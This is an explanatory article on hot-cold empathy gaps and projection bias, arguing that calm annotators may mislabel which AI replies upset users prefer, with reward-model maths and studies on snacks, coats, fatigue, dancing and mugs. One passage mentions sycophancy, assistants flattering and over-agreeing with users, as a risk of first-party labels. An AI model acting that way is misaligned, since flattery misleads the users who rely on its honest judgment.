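# Hot-cold empathy gaps in annotators judging emotionally charged situations

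## Calm raters, upset users and the idea of an empathy gap

A hot-cold empathy gap is an error people make when they predict wants or behaviour across emotional states. People who are calm underestimate how much anger, craving, pain or exhaustion would change what a person wants, and people in such a state underestimate how much will change once it passes. Psychologists and behavioural economists have described the error since the 1990s, often in people predicting their own wants or behaviour. It matters for AI assistants because developers train and test them partly on the judgments of annotators, people paid to rate or compare AI responses. An annotator usually reads a message from a user who may have been furious, desperate or half asleep when writing it.

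In an invented example, a user who is furious after a quarrel with her sister writes to an assistant near midnight, describes what the sister said, and asks for help with a message to her. The assistant generates two candidate replies. Reply A acknowledges the anger and gives no advice yet. Reply B offers a calm plan for repairing the relationship, which is to wait until morning, open with something conciliatory, and suggest a phone call. The next day, a calm, well-rested annotator reads the message and both replies and marks B as better. B may be the better reply, or it may only look better to someone who isn't angry, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which.

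### From one comparison to a reward model

The annotator's mark becomes a preference label, which records that a rater judged one response better than another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a dataset of these labels as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Annotators often provide more detail than this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes early work in which annotators used an eight-point scale, ranging from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but developers reduced each rating to a binary choice before training.

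Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra output that gives each response a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

Here D is the value of A minus the value of B. If D is 0, each is equally likely to be chosen. If D is 2, A wins about 88% of the time, and if D is −1, it wins about 27% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. During training, the developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model scores B one point above A, the penalty is about 0.31 when the label is B and 1.31 when it is A, so the less expected label changes the scores more. Finally, the developers train the assistant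 to produce responses that score well. If annotators keep choosing B in cases like the quarrel, the assistant will learn to respond to furious users with plans.

Preference training is largely about choices like this. Lambert illustrates what it changes in a model with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One brisk reply in effect tells the user to stop overthinking it, while a warmer one calls the stress normal before giving any advice.

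D measures the value to whoever made the choice. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score stands for whatever aspects of the response the annotator, or other source of feedback, was using. The user affects the score only through the text of the message and the annotator's idea of the person behind it. The reward model also returns one score for a given message and reply, so it cannot value the reply differently at midnight and the following afternoon. Lambert makes a related point about the whole method, which is that reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards, while human preferences keep drifting.

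Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and that AI systems also supply labels, in a proportion nobody has published. Some companies also collect labels from users, Lambert adds, by showing them two replies during ordinary use and recording which one they choose. A rating is first-party if it comes from the person who wrote the message and third-party if it comes from someone who only reads the conversation. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should also label the replies, and connects this question with sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter and over-agree. An angry user might well choose the reply that takes their side, which is a reason besides convenience to use outside raters.

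The annotator's task also matters. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) asked third-party annotators to assess each dialogue as if they were the users, and averaged three annotators' scores. These annotators had to predict the users' assessments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead told 3,603 annotators in five countries to rely solely on their own opinions and personal preferences. Annotators who follow that instruction are not predicting what anyone else wants, so their answers cannot be wrong predictions. An error arises if a developer later treats a calm annotator's own preference as a stand-in for what an upset user wants.

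### Hot states, cold states and visceral factors

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) sought to explain why people knowingly act against their own interest. The explanation rests on what Loewenstein calls visceral factors, which include drives such as hunger, thirst and sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain, and craving for a drug. By definition, a visceral factor feels good or, more often, bad in itself, and it changes how desirable different things and actions are relative to one another. Anger, for example, is typically unpleasant and increases a person's taste for aggressive acts.

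Loewenstein gives four reasons for distinguishing visceral factors, such as anger, from tastes. First, it clearly makes sense to ask whether a person would be better off angry or calm, but whether they would be better off with different tastes is a philosophical puzzle. Second, visceral factors rise and fall predictably with circumstances and don't permanently change a person's dispositions. Third, they change faster than tastes. Fourth, they depend on different brain mechanisms, with tastes closer to stored information about what one likes. These differences make it reasonable to describe the user in the quarrel case as one person with two standards. Between midnight and the next afternoon, the user has acquired no new views about sisters or advice, but their anger has subsided and their ranking of A and B may have changed with it.

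Loewenstein writes the value of something as v(x, a, t), where x is the thing, a is the level of the visceral factor and t is the delay before one gets it. Each visceral factor has a natural zero, the level at which it does not affect a person's well-being when the relevant thing is absent. Someone whose hunger is at zero, for example, is no worse off for having no food in the house. A cold state can then be defined fairly exactly as one in which the relevant factors are at or near zero, and a hot state as one in which at least one of them is well above it.

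Loewenstein describes hot and cold states as lying on a continuum of intensity, and behaviour changes along it. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early, and someone who knows how hard it will be to get up puts the alarm clock across the room. At the hot end, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. A user who is mildly irritated with a sister therefore poses a much smaller problem for an annotator than one who is shaking with rage. Annotators may themselves be tired or hungry near the end of a long shift, so "calm" here means only that they are not in the state the user was in.

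### The kinds of empathy gap

In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) define empathy gaps as underestimates of how much emotional situations influence people's attitudes, preferences and behaviour. They use "emotional" broadly, for moods, specific emotions such as embarrassment, drives such as hunger, and states such as pain and craving. The definition covers only errors in which the predictor expects too little change. An annotator who wrongly assumed that every angry user wants only soothing would be making the opposite error, overestimating anger's influence.

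Empathy gaps differ by whether the predictor is in a hot or cold state, whether the prediction is about oneself or someone else, and, if it is about oneself, whether it concerns the future or the past. The quarrel includes an example of each kind.

| Whom the prediction concerns | Cold-to-hot gap | Hot-to-cold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself, later | At lunch, before the quarrel, the user expects to stay polite whatever the sister brings up | At midnight the user feels certain of still wanting to cut her off next month |
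| Oneself, earlier | A week afterwards the user cannot understand why a sensible plan seemed so insulting | At midnight the user cannot understand the patience of last week's messages to her |
| Someone else | The annotator expects a furious user to welcome a plan | The user takes it for granted that a calm friend will want the sister punished too |

Researchers have studied cold-to-hot gaps more than hot-to-cold gaps. Van Boven and colleagues list many cold-to-hot results, including that people who have just eaten a large meal overestimate how well they will later resist food. They list fewer hot-to-cold results, one of which is that hungry people think a piece of chocolate cake would tempt them even after a big dinner. They suspect that researchers found cold-to-hot gaps more useful to study because addiction and other conduct in the heat of the moment cause obvious trouble. The imbalance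 is not good evidence that hot-to-cold gaps are rare.

People can misjudge even a visceral state they have been through, though this backward-looking gap is easy to overlook. Loewenstein argues that memory stores the circumstances of such a state much better than the state itself. In one survey Loewenstein cites, people recalled a painful event; 59% could remember at least something of how the pain felt, 41% could remember nothing of the sensation, and none reported feeling it again. An interviewer of people who had confessed or betrayed friends under Stalin's police told Loewenstein that those broken by lack of sleep or by hours of standing in one position seemed especially haunted by having given in, even years later. Loewenstein suggests they could no longer see why such apparently mild methods had worked. Our user has the same difficulty when asked a week later what would have helped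 at midnight. The user has the advantage of having been there, but is still making a cold-to-hot prediction from a partial memory.

Loewenstein proposes that people underestimate the force of visceral factors on others much as they do on their own future selves, and uses the term "empathic gulf" for both cases. Loewenstein calls this and six other claims "propositions" to mark them as tentative, while noting some research support for each. The word "gap" came into use soon afterwards. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) credits Loewenstein and co-workers with the phrase "intrapersonal empathy gap", for the trouble people have empathizing with their own future selves, and reports that this group concentrated on the cold-to-hot direction. The comparison thus began with the familiar difficulty of understanding other people and applied it to oneself. Writers now use "hot-cold empathy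 gap" loosely for every cell of the table. The annotator's case belongs in the bottom left cell, a cold-to-hot gap about someone else, and evidence from the other cells applies to it only by analogy or with further argument.

### Caring, taste and overruling

An annotator with an empathy gap may still care about an upset user. In *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, a 2007 article on why some victims attract help and others do not, Loewenstein and Small distinguish empathy, the ability to experience what another person feels, from sympathy, which is emotional concern for that person. Neither guarantees the other, since a bully can use a good grasp of someone's feelings to hurt them more, and a person can want to help a sufferer without feeling anything like the suffering. Loewenstein had given an example of sympathy without empathy in the 1996 paper. When a friend mentioned having back trouble,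 Loewenstein responded sympathetically, but the friend's pain seemed hardly real until Loewenstein suffered a back injury while gardening.

The annotator who picks B may be in the same position as Loewenstein before the gardening. The annotator can kindly want the user and the sister to make up and still misjudge how a plan reads to someone in a rage. Telling annotators to care more about users might not fix that. Loewenstein and Small add, however, that people who are well disposed towards someone usually sympathize once they grasp that person's misery.

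Ordinary differences in taste are harder to separate from an empathy gap. Preference labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. An annotator who likes structured answers might misjudge a user who never likes being told what to do, and the user's anger would play no part in the mistake. An empathy gap depends on emotional state, so it should grow as the user's emotion gets stronger and shrink if the annotator is in a similar state, while a difference in taste should stay about the same. A single disagreement over one pair of replies cannot show which of the two caused it.

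An annotator can also choose B without mispredicting anything. Loewenstein distinguishes two tendencies: people underestimate how strongly visceral factors drive others, and they give those factors little weight when deciding on someone else's behalf. An annotator might know full well that the user wants A tonight and still mark B, believing that rage should not settle the choice. Loewenstein remarks in favour of such detachment that few of the classic tragedies would have happened had the protagonists handed their decisions to a disinterested party. Whether annotators should overrule users like this depends on which of the user's standards a rating should match, which is a separate question from whether they predict users accurately. The label is the same whether the annotator mispredicted the user or overruled them.

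### Three quantities

To measure an annotator's error, we need to distinguish three things. The user's in-the-moment standard is what the user wants from the response while furious. The user's calm standard is what the same user, after calming down, would want the response to have been. The annotator's guess is what the annotator thinks the user wants.

Suppose that D, the value of A minus the value of B (the plan), is +2 for the user at midnight, when the user wants to be heard and finds the plan insufferable. By the next afternoon D is −1, because the user would now rather have had the plan. The annotator, guessing the midnight value, allows too little for the anger and settles on −0.4. (Economists call this pattern projection bias and model the guess as falling between the true value in the other state and the predictor's current preference.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user would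 choose A about 88% of the time at midnight and 27% of the time the next day, and an annotator acting on the guess would choose it about 40% of the time. The guess misses the in-the-moment standard by 2.4 but the calm standard by only 0.6. Anyone who reports that annotators disagree with users therefore has to say when the users gave their answers.

An empathy gap requires a difference between what the user wants while upset and what they would want when calm, since otherwise the hot state has no effect for the annotator to underestimate. If an upset user wants A at midnight and would still have wanted A a week later, an annotator who guessed B has misread the user, and would probably have misread them when they were calm too.

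## Projection bias as a formula, and its effect on a preference label

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin give a formula for the errors people make when predicting their own future tastes. They assume that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much they will change. For example, diners who order at the start of a meal know they will be less hungry by the end, but still order too much.

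### The formula

In its simplest version the model is a weighted average:

predicted u(c, s) = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

Here c is whatever the person consumes or experiences, such as a snack, a coat or an assistant's reply. The person is in state s′ now and is predicting for state s. The function u gives the utility of c, meaning how good c is for the person in a particular state. So u(c, s) is the true value of c in the state they are predicting for, and u(c, s′) is its value in their present state. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the present state in the prediction.

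A person with a = 0 predicts correctly how they will feel about c in the other state, while a person with a = 1 expects to feel exactly as they do now. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone who is hungry and 2 after they have had lunch. With a = 0.4, the person who has just eaten predicts that the bar will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 when they are hungry. In the hot-to-cold direction, the hungry person predicts that it will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 after lunch.

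An annotator compares two replies, so what matters is the difference in value between them. Writing the formula once for reply A and once for reply B, and subtracting, gives the same weighted average for D:

predicted D = (1 − a) × D in the other state + a × D in the present state

If an emotional state changes the value of both replies equally, the change cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. An annotator could badly underestimate how unpleasant it is to be furious, whichever reply arrives, and still rank the replies correctly, provided the anger lowers the value of both equally. The error that matters for a preference label is misjudging how much the anger changes the value of A relative to B.

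In a 2002 working-paper version of the article, Loewenstein and colleagues also prove that projection bias cannot make a person abandon a plan if the difference in utility between any two options is the same in every state. Their example is a student who takes up smoking at college and intends to quit at graduation. The student may underestimate the damage to their health and still quit on schedule, if they correctly predicted the craving. If they underestimated the craving, they may go on smoking.

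### What the model assumes

In the model, people foresee which state they will be in and misjudge only how it will change their tastes. An annotator in the model knows that the user is furious but underestimates how much fury changes the ranking of the replies. Loewenstein and colleagues note that it would make little difference to assume instead that people understand the effect of each state but underestimate how much their state will change. Under either assumption, people predict tastes that are too close to their current ones.

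The guess also has to lie between the two true values, so the model cannot represent an annotator who gets the direction of the change wrong or overestimates its size. Loewenstein and colleagues know of one case that may break the rule about direction. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they tend to become more irritated by it.

A stronger assumption is that one value of a holds for every pair of states. Loewenstein and colleagues call this too restrictive for a general definition, but accept it because it keeps the algebra simple. The assumption would mean that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at predicting what they would want in either condition. It would also mean that people who have eaten can't predict hunger well if hungry people predict fullness badly. A value of a measured on snacks may therefore be a poor guide to predictions about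 rage.

People in the model do not notice that they are mispredicting. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone could know about projection bias in general, and avoid food shops when hungry, but still make the mistake on each occasion.

### Snacks

The snack experiment in *Predicting Hunger* comes close to measuring *a* directly. Read and van Leeuwen approached employees at banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and shops in Amsterdam, and offered each a free snack to be delivered a week later. They told people whether the snack would come just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and asked them to choose on the spot between fruit (apples or bananas) and junk food (crisps, coated nuts or chocolate bars). They also varied when they asked, so some people chose while hungry and others just after eating. The analysis covers 200 employees, 50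 in each of four groups, none of whom had been told it was an experiment. The table gives the share who chose junk food.

| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing after lunch | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people reveal their true tastes when they choose in the same state they will be eating in. If so, hunger raises the share choosing junk food from 26% to 78%, or by 52 points. People who had just eaten, choosing for a hungry afternoon, allowed for 30 of those points and missed 22, which gives a = 22/52, or about 0.42. Hungry people choosing for after lunch missed 16 points, which gives about 0.31. (One table in the paper implies that 44% of this group chose junk food, not 42%, which would make a 0.35.) These figures use shares of people where the model uses utilities, but this makes little difference,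 since converting each share into a value of D with the Bradley-Terry model gives 0.44 and 0.31.

Inexperience is a poor explanation for the result, because hunger is one of the most familiar visceral states and Read and van Leeuwen deliberately chose a situation as ordinary as a trip to the snack machine. They also found a second effect that is easy to confuse with projection bias. When they returned a week later, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier choice, and most of those who had asked for fruit now took junk food. Among people who were hungry on both occasions, 9 of the 11 who had chosen fruit switched. These people had not needed to imagine a different state, since they were already hungry when they first chose.

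Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to self-control. People want their future selves to be more disciplined than they are willing to be today, like a smoker who plans to quit after one last cigarette. If Read and van Leeuwen had treated the second choices as people's true tastes, the empathy gap would have looked much larger. Anyone estimating the parameter *a* has to decide which choices reflect true tastes, and has to distinguish people who mispredict a desire from people who foresee it and disapprove of it.

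### Coats, cars and swimming pools

Field evidence comes mostly from purchases that outlast the weather on the day people make them. A winter coat lasts for years, so the temperature on the day someone orders it should have little effect on how much they value it. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) found that when the order-day temperature was 30°F lower, the probability that a buyer would return a cold-weather item was 3.95 percent higher. The projection account is that buyers who felt cold overestimated how much they would want the item, then returned it once the feeling had passed.

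The same pattern appears in much larger purchases. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* analyses more than 40 million vehicle transactions and 4 million house purchases. The weather on the day affects whether people buy a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car, and a swimming pool adds more to the price of a house in hot weather. The effect on house prices is small. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) puts the difference between the warm and cold months at about $1,600 on houses with pools that sold for $398,000 on average.

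Weather might influence buyers without changing their predictions of their own tastes. A cold morning, for example, may remind people that they need a coat. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) mentions this kind of explanation for several field results, including the finding that people in China buy more health insurance on polluted days and tend to cancel it if the air clears during the cooling-off period. A reminder could explain the purchase, but it explains the cancellation less easily, unless people give too much weight to whatever has their attention at the moment. That tendency would be hard to distinguish from projection bias in sales records. Field data show that present conditions affect decisions about the future, but they are weaker evidence about the mechanism.

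### Tired workers

Experiments on effort are closer to the annotator's problem, because exhaustion is a hot state that experimenters can produce on demand. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, some immediately and some on later dates. Participants chose 4–12% fewer tasks when they decided just after working than just before. Today's tiredness should not affect choices about work on a later date, since it will have worn off by then.

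Participants also chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. This is present bias, which puts extra weight on immediate comfort, and it resembles the self-control effect in the snack experiment. Augenblick and Rabin had to estimate it alongside projection bias. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that Augenblick and Rabin's estimates of *a* range from 0.27 to 0.53, and that Augenblick and Rabin urge caution because the estimates depend on strong assumptions about how quickly effort becomes more burdensome.

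In their own experiment, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch paid people online to count symbols in a grid, which took about 75 seconds a round. After 5 rounds, 298 workers predicted how many extra rounds they would accept for $3 once they had finished 20. They predicted 22.1 on average but later accepted 17.0, an overestimate of about 30%. Workers earned a bonus if their prediction came within 5 rounds of what they later accepted. Of those who missed the bonus, 93 had predicted too many rounds and 23 too few.

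Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch compare this 30% with the published estimates of a and find good agreement, but the two numbers measure different things. The 30% is the error as a share of the rounds tired workers accepted, while a is the error as a share of the difference between the rounds fresh and tired workers accept. Calculating a requires knowing how many rounds fresh workers would have accepted for $3, but the experiment offered them $2, for which they accepted 21.3. If acceptance rises in proportion to pay, they would have accepted about 32 rounds for $3, which makes a roughly 0.34. If the cost of effort rises with the square of the rounds, they would have accepted about 26, which makes a roughly 0.56.

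Some of the error may also be ordinary ignorance of how tedious the task becomes, since the workers had never done 20 rounds when they made their predictions. The bonus would tend to reduce the error, because workers could earn it by sticking to their prediction. A separate group of tired workers, who weren't asked for a prediction, accepted 20.4 rounds. Measured against that group, the overestimate shrinks from 5.1 rounds to 1.7. Asking for a prediction seems to have changed what people later accepted, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch don't have an explanation for this.

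For the catalogue orders, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch give a range for a of 0.31 to 0.50. With the transcription experiment included, the published estimates range from about 0.27 to 0.53, and the calculation from the snack data falls inside that range. This suggests that people predicting their own tastes in everyday matters often miss between a quarter and a half of the change. However, these estimates come from studies of coat orders and paid work, where nobody was predicting what an enraged person would want to read. Annotators also predict someone else's tastes, which introduces errors that don't arise when people predict their own.

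### The quarrel in numbers

The following is a constructed illustration, not a measurement. It applies the formula to the quarrel, where B is the calm plan and D is again +2 for the furious user and −1 for the same user when calm. Suppose that the annotator is calm, that their calm tastes happen to match the user's, and that they try to choose what the furious user would want. Then:

predicted D = (1 − a) × 2 + a × (−1) = 2 − 3a

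Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the share of comparisons that A wins.

| a | Annotator's predicted D | Share of comparisons A wins | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | 88% | A |
| 0.3 | +1.1 | 75% | A |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 62% | A |
| 2/3 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 40% | B |
| 1 | −1.0 | 27% | B |

With a = 0.5, annotators choose A 62% of the time instead of 88%. At a = 2/3, 2 − 3a equals zero and they choose A and B equally often. Above that value the majority label flips to B, as it does at a = 0.8.

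The published estimates of a are all below two thirds. If they carried over to annotators, A would still win between 60% and 77% of comparisons in this example. A reward model fitted to many such labels would learn a weaker preference for A, with a gap of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 between the replies instead of the gap of 2 it would have learned from the furious user's own choices.

Other considerations can more easily outweigh a diluted preference. Suppose B is also better laid out, which is worth 0.6 to the user in any state. D is now +1.4 for the furious user, who would choose A 80% of the time, and −1.6 for the calm one. An annotator with a = 0.5 predicts a D of −0.1 and leans slightly towards B. The label has flipped at a value of a within the published range, even though anger affects the user exactly as much as before.

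If the furious user prefers A and the calm user prefers B, the label flips when a exceeds the furious user's D divided by the difference between the furious and calm values of D. This threshold is 2/3 in the original example and 1.4/3, or about 0.47, with the better layout. Flips are therefore most likely when the furious user only slightly prefers A and the calm user strongly prefers B. If the user prefers the same reply in both states, no value of a can flip the label, because an average of two numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. Projection bias can then only make the preference look weaker or stronger than it is.

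### Why more labels leave the error in place

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to collect more labels, which reduces the effect of noise. Two annotators with the same guess may mark different replies because one was distracted or the choice was close. If annotators choose independently, these random differences average out. The standard error of the share choosing A, meaning its typical distance from the long-run value, is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000.

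Collecting more labels does not correct the bias. If every annotator has a = 0.5, the share choosing A converges on 62% rather than 88% as the number of labels grows. If 622 of 1,000 labels favour A, the reward model's penalty is smallest when the gap in scores is the logarithm of 622/378, or about 0.5. Ten times as many labels would give the same estimate with more precision.

Where the label has flipped, adding annotators makes the result worse. At a = 0.8, a single annotator picks B 60% of the time. A majority vote of 11 annotators picks B about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. A developer who recorded only the majority choice would get a nearly unanimous dataset that disagreed with the furious user.

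Differences between annotators don't remove the bias from the average either. If half have a = 0.3 and half have a = 0.7, their average prediction of D is +0.5, the same as if everyone had a = 0.5. Since a cannot be negative in the model, no annotator errs in the opposite direction to offset the others. Some real annotators might, for instance by assuming that an angry person can never bear advice, but a developer would need a reason to think that the errors balanced.

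Agreement between annotators falls and then rises as a increases, so it is not a reliable measure of a. Two annotators with a = 0 would pick the same reply in 79% of comparisons. At a = 2/3, they would agree in 50%, because each is guessing. At a = 1, they would agree in 61%, because they share a preference for the wrong reply.

### Why labels alone cannot reveal a

A developer who sees A win 62% of comparisons can infer a predicted D of +0.5, but many combinations of preferences and bias produce that number. For example, the annotator could have a = 0.5 and be judging for a user whose D is +2 when furious and −1 when calm, or the annotator could have no bias and the furious user's D could be only +0.5. Asking annotators for their own preferences while calm would supply the −1, but that would still leave one equation with both a and the furious user's actual D unknown.

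Labels on other messages don't solve this. A developer might measure how far the labels shift between mildly irritated users and furious ones. If D rises by 3 between calm and fury and annotators have a = 0.5, their predictions rise by 1.5, the same as if they had no bias and anger had half the effect. Loewenstein and colleagues state in the working paper that the model yields no predictions until someone specifies how true tastes change.

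The labels also don't show whether an annotator chose B because of a prediction error or for some other reason. In the original example, an annotator would choose A 27% of the time whether they had a = 1, were reporting a personal preference, or were deliberately overruling the furious user.

Read and van Leeuwen could calculate a because some of their participants chose while in the state they were choosing for. Without the 78% from hungry people choosing for a hungry afternoon, they could not have known whether the 56% from people who had just eaten was too low. Labels from calm annotators correspond to the 56%. The figure corresponding to the 78% would be what users choose while they are still angry, and it is missing. Correcting the labels would require either that figure or an estimate of a from another setting.

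## How people predict others by way of themselves

The published estimates of projection bias come from people predicting their own tastes, so they apply to annotators only if people's errors about themselves carry over to their predictions of others. Van Boven and colleagues argue that these errors do carry over because people predict others by first predicting themselves. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that we can picture other people's feelings only "by conceiving what we ourselves should feel in the like situation".

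### The dual judgment model

In their model, someone predicting a person in a different emotional state makes two judgments. One is a self-prediction of how they would react in that situation. The other is an adjustment for any differences they see between themselves and the other person. A calm annotator reading the midnight message would imagine being furious with a sister of their own and decide which reply they would want. They would then adjust if the user seemed, say, more hot-tempered than the annotator.

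For a preference label, this amounts to a sum:

guess at the user's D = annotator's prediction of their own D when furious + adjustment

In the quarrel example, an annotator who shares the user's tastes and has a = 0.5 predicts a D of +0.5 for themselves when furious, although the true value is +2 for both people. The two are alike, so the correct adjustment is zero, but an annotator who makes no adjustment still misses the user's D by 1.5 because they have misjudged themselves. A wrong adjustment can make the error larger or smaller. For example, an annotator who thinks other people take advice better than they themselves do might subtract 0.7, which gives a D of −0.2, and favour the plan.

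Earlier research on social projection, the tendency to assume that others resemble oneself, usually required people to judge only how similar others were to them. In a well-known experiment, students who agreed to walk around wearing a sandwich board expected more of their peers to agree than students who refused did. Their peers faced the same request, so the students didn't have to account for a difference in situation. Other researchers studied predictions across different situations but assumed that people start from their own present view and adjust once for all the differences.

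If people predict others by making one adjustment from their own present state, that state should affect the predictions directly. In the dual judgment model, it should affect them only by changing what people predict for themselves.

People report putting themselves in the other person's place. Van Boven and colleagues asked students to imagine the thoughts of three hikers stranded without food in Alaska, and 79% mentioned imagining themselves there. In another study, 139 students read about either a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died during birth. They rated how far they had mentally traded places with that person, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal). Women reading about the man averaged 1.27 and men reading about the mother averaged 0.98, although neither group could ever have the experience they read about. About half the students listed a similar experience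 of their own, such as being angry with a professor over an unfair grade.

An annotator can probably find such a memory for almost any message, but the memory may not make the prediction more accurate. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which new mothers felt they understood other new mothers better than pregnant women did, but were no better at identifying what those mothers were thinking.

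### Gym-goers and lost hikers

Van Boven and colleagues tested whether a bodily state affects people's predictions about others by affecting their predictions about themselves. They approached people entering a campus gym for at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise and randomly assigned them to answer a short survey before or after exercising. Everyone read about three hikers lost without food or water and said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers and for themselves in the same situation.

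Before exercise, 57% said that thirst would be worse for the hikers and 61% said it would be worse for themselves. After exercise, both figures rose by 31 points, to 88% and 92%. A path analysis then estimated how strongly each variable predicted another while holding the rest constant. Exercise made people warmer and thirstier, which in turn made them more likely to predict that they themselves would be bothered by thirst. Only this self-prediction predicted their answers about the hikers, and exercise and thirst added nothing once it was included.

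This pattern fits the dual judgment model better than it fits a single adjustment. However, the evidence is a correlation between two answers on the same survey, and people who wanted to be consistent might have matched their answers about themselves to their answers about the hikers. The hikers were also invented, so there was no correct answer to check the predictions against. At least one group must have been wrong on average, but the experiment cannot show that the calm group was.

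### Dancing for five dollars

Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, offered a random half of 270 students in a lecture hall $5 to dance alone on stage for a minute to Rick James's "Super Freak", and asked the other half to imagine the offer. Everyone stated the lowest price at which they would dance and guessed the price of a randomly chosen student who faced the real offer. The researchers could check these guesses against the prices stated by the students who faced the real offer. An earlier experiment with 174 students used miming instead of dancing, and students guessed the average price of those facing the real offer.

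| | Own lowest price | Price expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing, real offer | $52.88 | $19.22 |
| Dancing, imagined offer | $21.07 | $12.71 |
| Miming, real offer | $19.61 | $11.32 |
| Miming, imagined offer | $11.24 | $8.57 |

Students who only imagined dancing put their own price at $21, when the real one was about $53. They then assumed that other students would be less embarrassed and lowered the figure to $13. Because the researchers assigned students at random, the correct adjustment was zero on average. The researchers averaged the prices on a logarithmic scale, so it makes sense to compare the errors as ratios. By that measure, students' error in predicting themselves accounts for about two thirds of the total error in both experiments.

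The students' decisions follow the same pattern. Only 8% of those who faced the real dance agreed to it. Among those who imagined it, 31% thought they would agree and 36% thought the other student would.

Students facing the real dance did not have to imagine a different state, but they still expected someone else to accept $19. The article also reports that 31% of them expected the other student to agree for $5, which looks like a misprint. With groups of this size, the difference between 36% and 31% would give a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far two groups differ) of about 0.6, but the article reports 13.34, exactly what 16% would give. On either figure, students who shared the other person's state still overestimated that person's courage. An annotator as angry as the user could likewise adjust wrongly.

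Some of the difference between real and imagined offers may come from careless or boastful answers to a question with no consequences. A later experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2012), students overestimated their willingness to sing or dance for a few dollars, but those who first watched short films that aroused mild fear and anger predicted much more accurately.

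The dancing experiment also suggests that people don't infer what others want from what they believe others are thinking. Students rated how much they had thought about being judged and about the money, and guessed how much the other student had thought about each. Only their own price predicted the price they expected the other student to ask, while their guesses about that student's thoughts did not. If annotators work the same way, an annotator could describe an upset user's state of mind accurately and still choose the reply they imagine they would want themselves.

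Woltin, Yzerbyt and Corneille (2011), in *On reducing an empathy gap*, used tasks full of words such as "we" and "our" to make people see themselves as more like others. Their 89 Belgian students only imagined dancing. Among those who did the "we" tasks, students who judged themselves first asked €39 and expected another student to ask €24, while students who judged the other student first asked €22 and expected €16. The difference between the two prices shrank, but mainly because students lowered their own. Woltin and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the self-predictions worse, since people who really face a performance ask for more. Annotators who predict that a user will react as they would themselves are no more accurate if they are wrong about their own reactions.

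The adjustment can also reduce the error. Van Boven and colleagues report that people think they are more prone than others to respectable emotions such as embarrassment, but less prone to questionable ones such as self-interest. An annotator who thinks they are slower to anger than most users would adjust towards the furious user's preference, which would correct some of the error in their self-prediction.

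This may help explain a finding that seems to conflict with the model. Dunning, who helped develop the model, reports in The Psychologist that people generally predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. They could not do so if they simply copied their self-predictions, but they could if adjusting those predictions for other people removed some of the error. For embarrassment, the adjustment makes predictions less accurate, and it is unclear which way annotators adjust for anger.

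### Owners and buyers of mugs

People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein treat ownership as a psychological state in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (2000), and test whether people can predict how someone in the other state would value an object. In two experiments with 104 Cornell students, they gave about half the students a mug. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept, buyers stated the highest price they would pay, and each group guessed the other's average price.

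Across both experiments, owners wanted $5.78 and buyers would pay $1.69. Buyers guessed that owners wanted $4.18, and owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.30. Each group therefore underestimated the true difference of $4.09 by about $1.60, so *a*, the share of the difference missed, is about 0.39 for both groups. This is close to published estimates for people predicting their own tastes, although the error here also includes any mistakes in adjusting for differences between people.

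Neither an incentive to try harder nor knowledge of the endowment effect noticeably improved students' guesses. Students offered $2 for guessing within 50 cents of the true average were off by $1.87 on average, compared with $2.28 for students without the bonus. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 43 students the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Students who had been taught about the endowment effect in their course, with a mug experiment as the example, did no better than students who had not.

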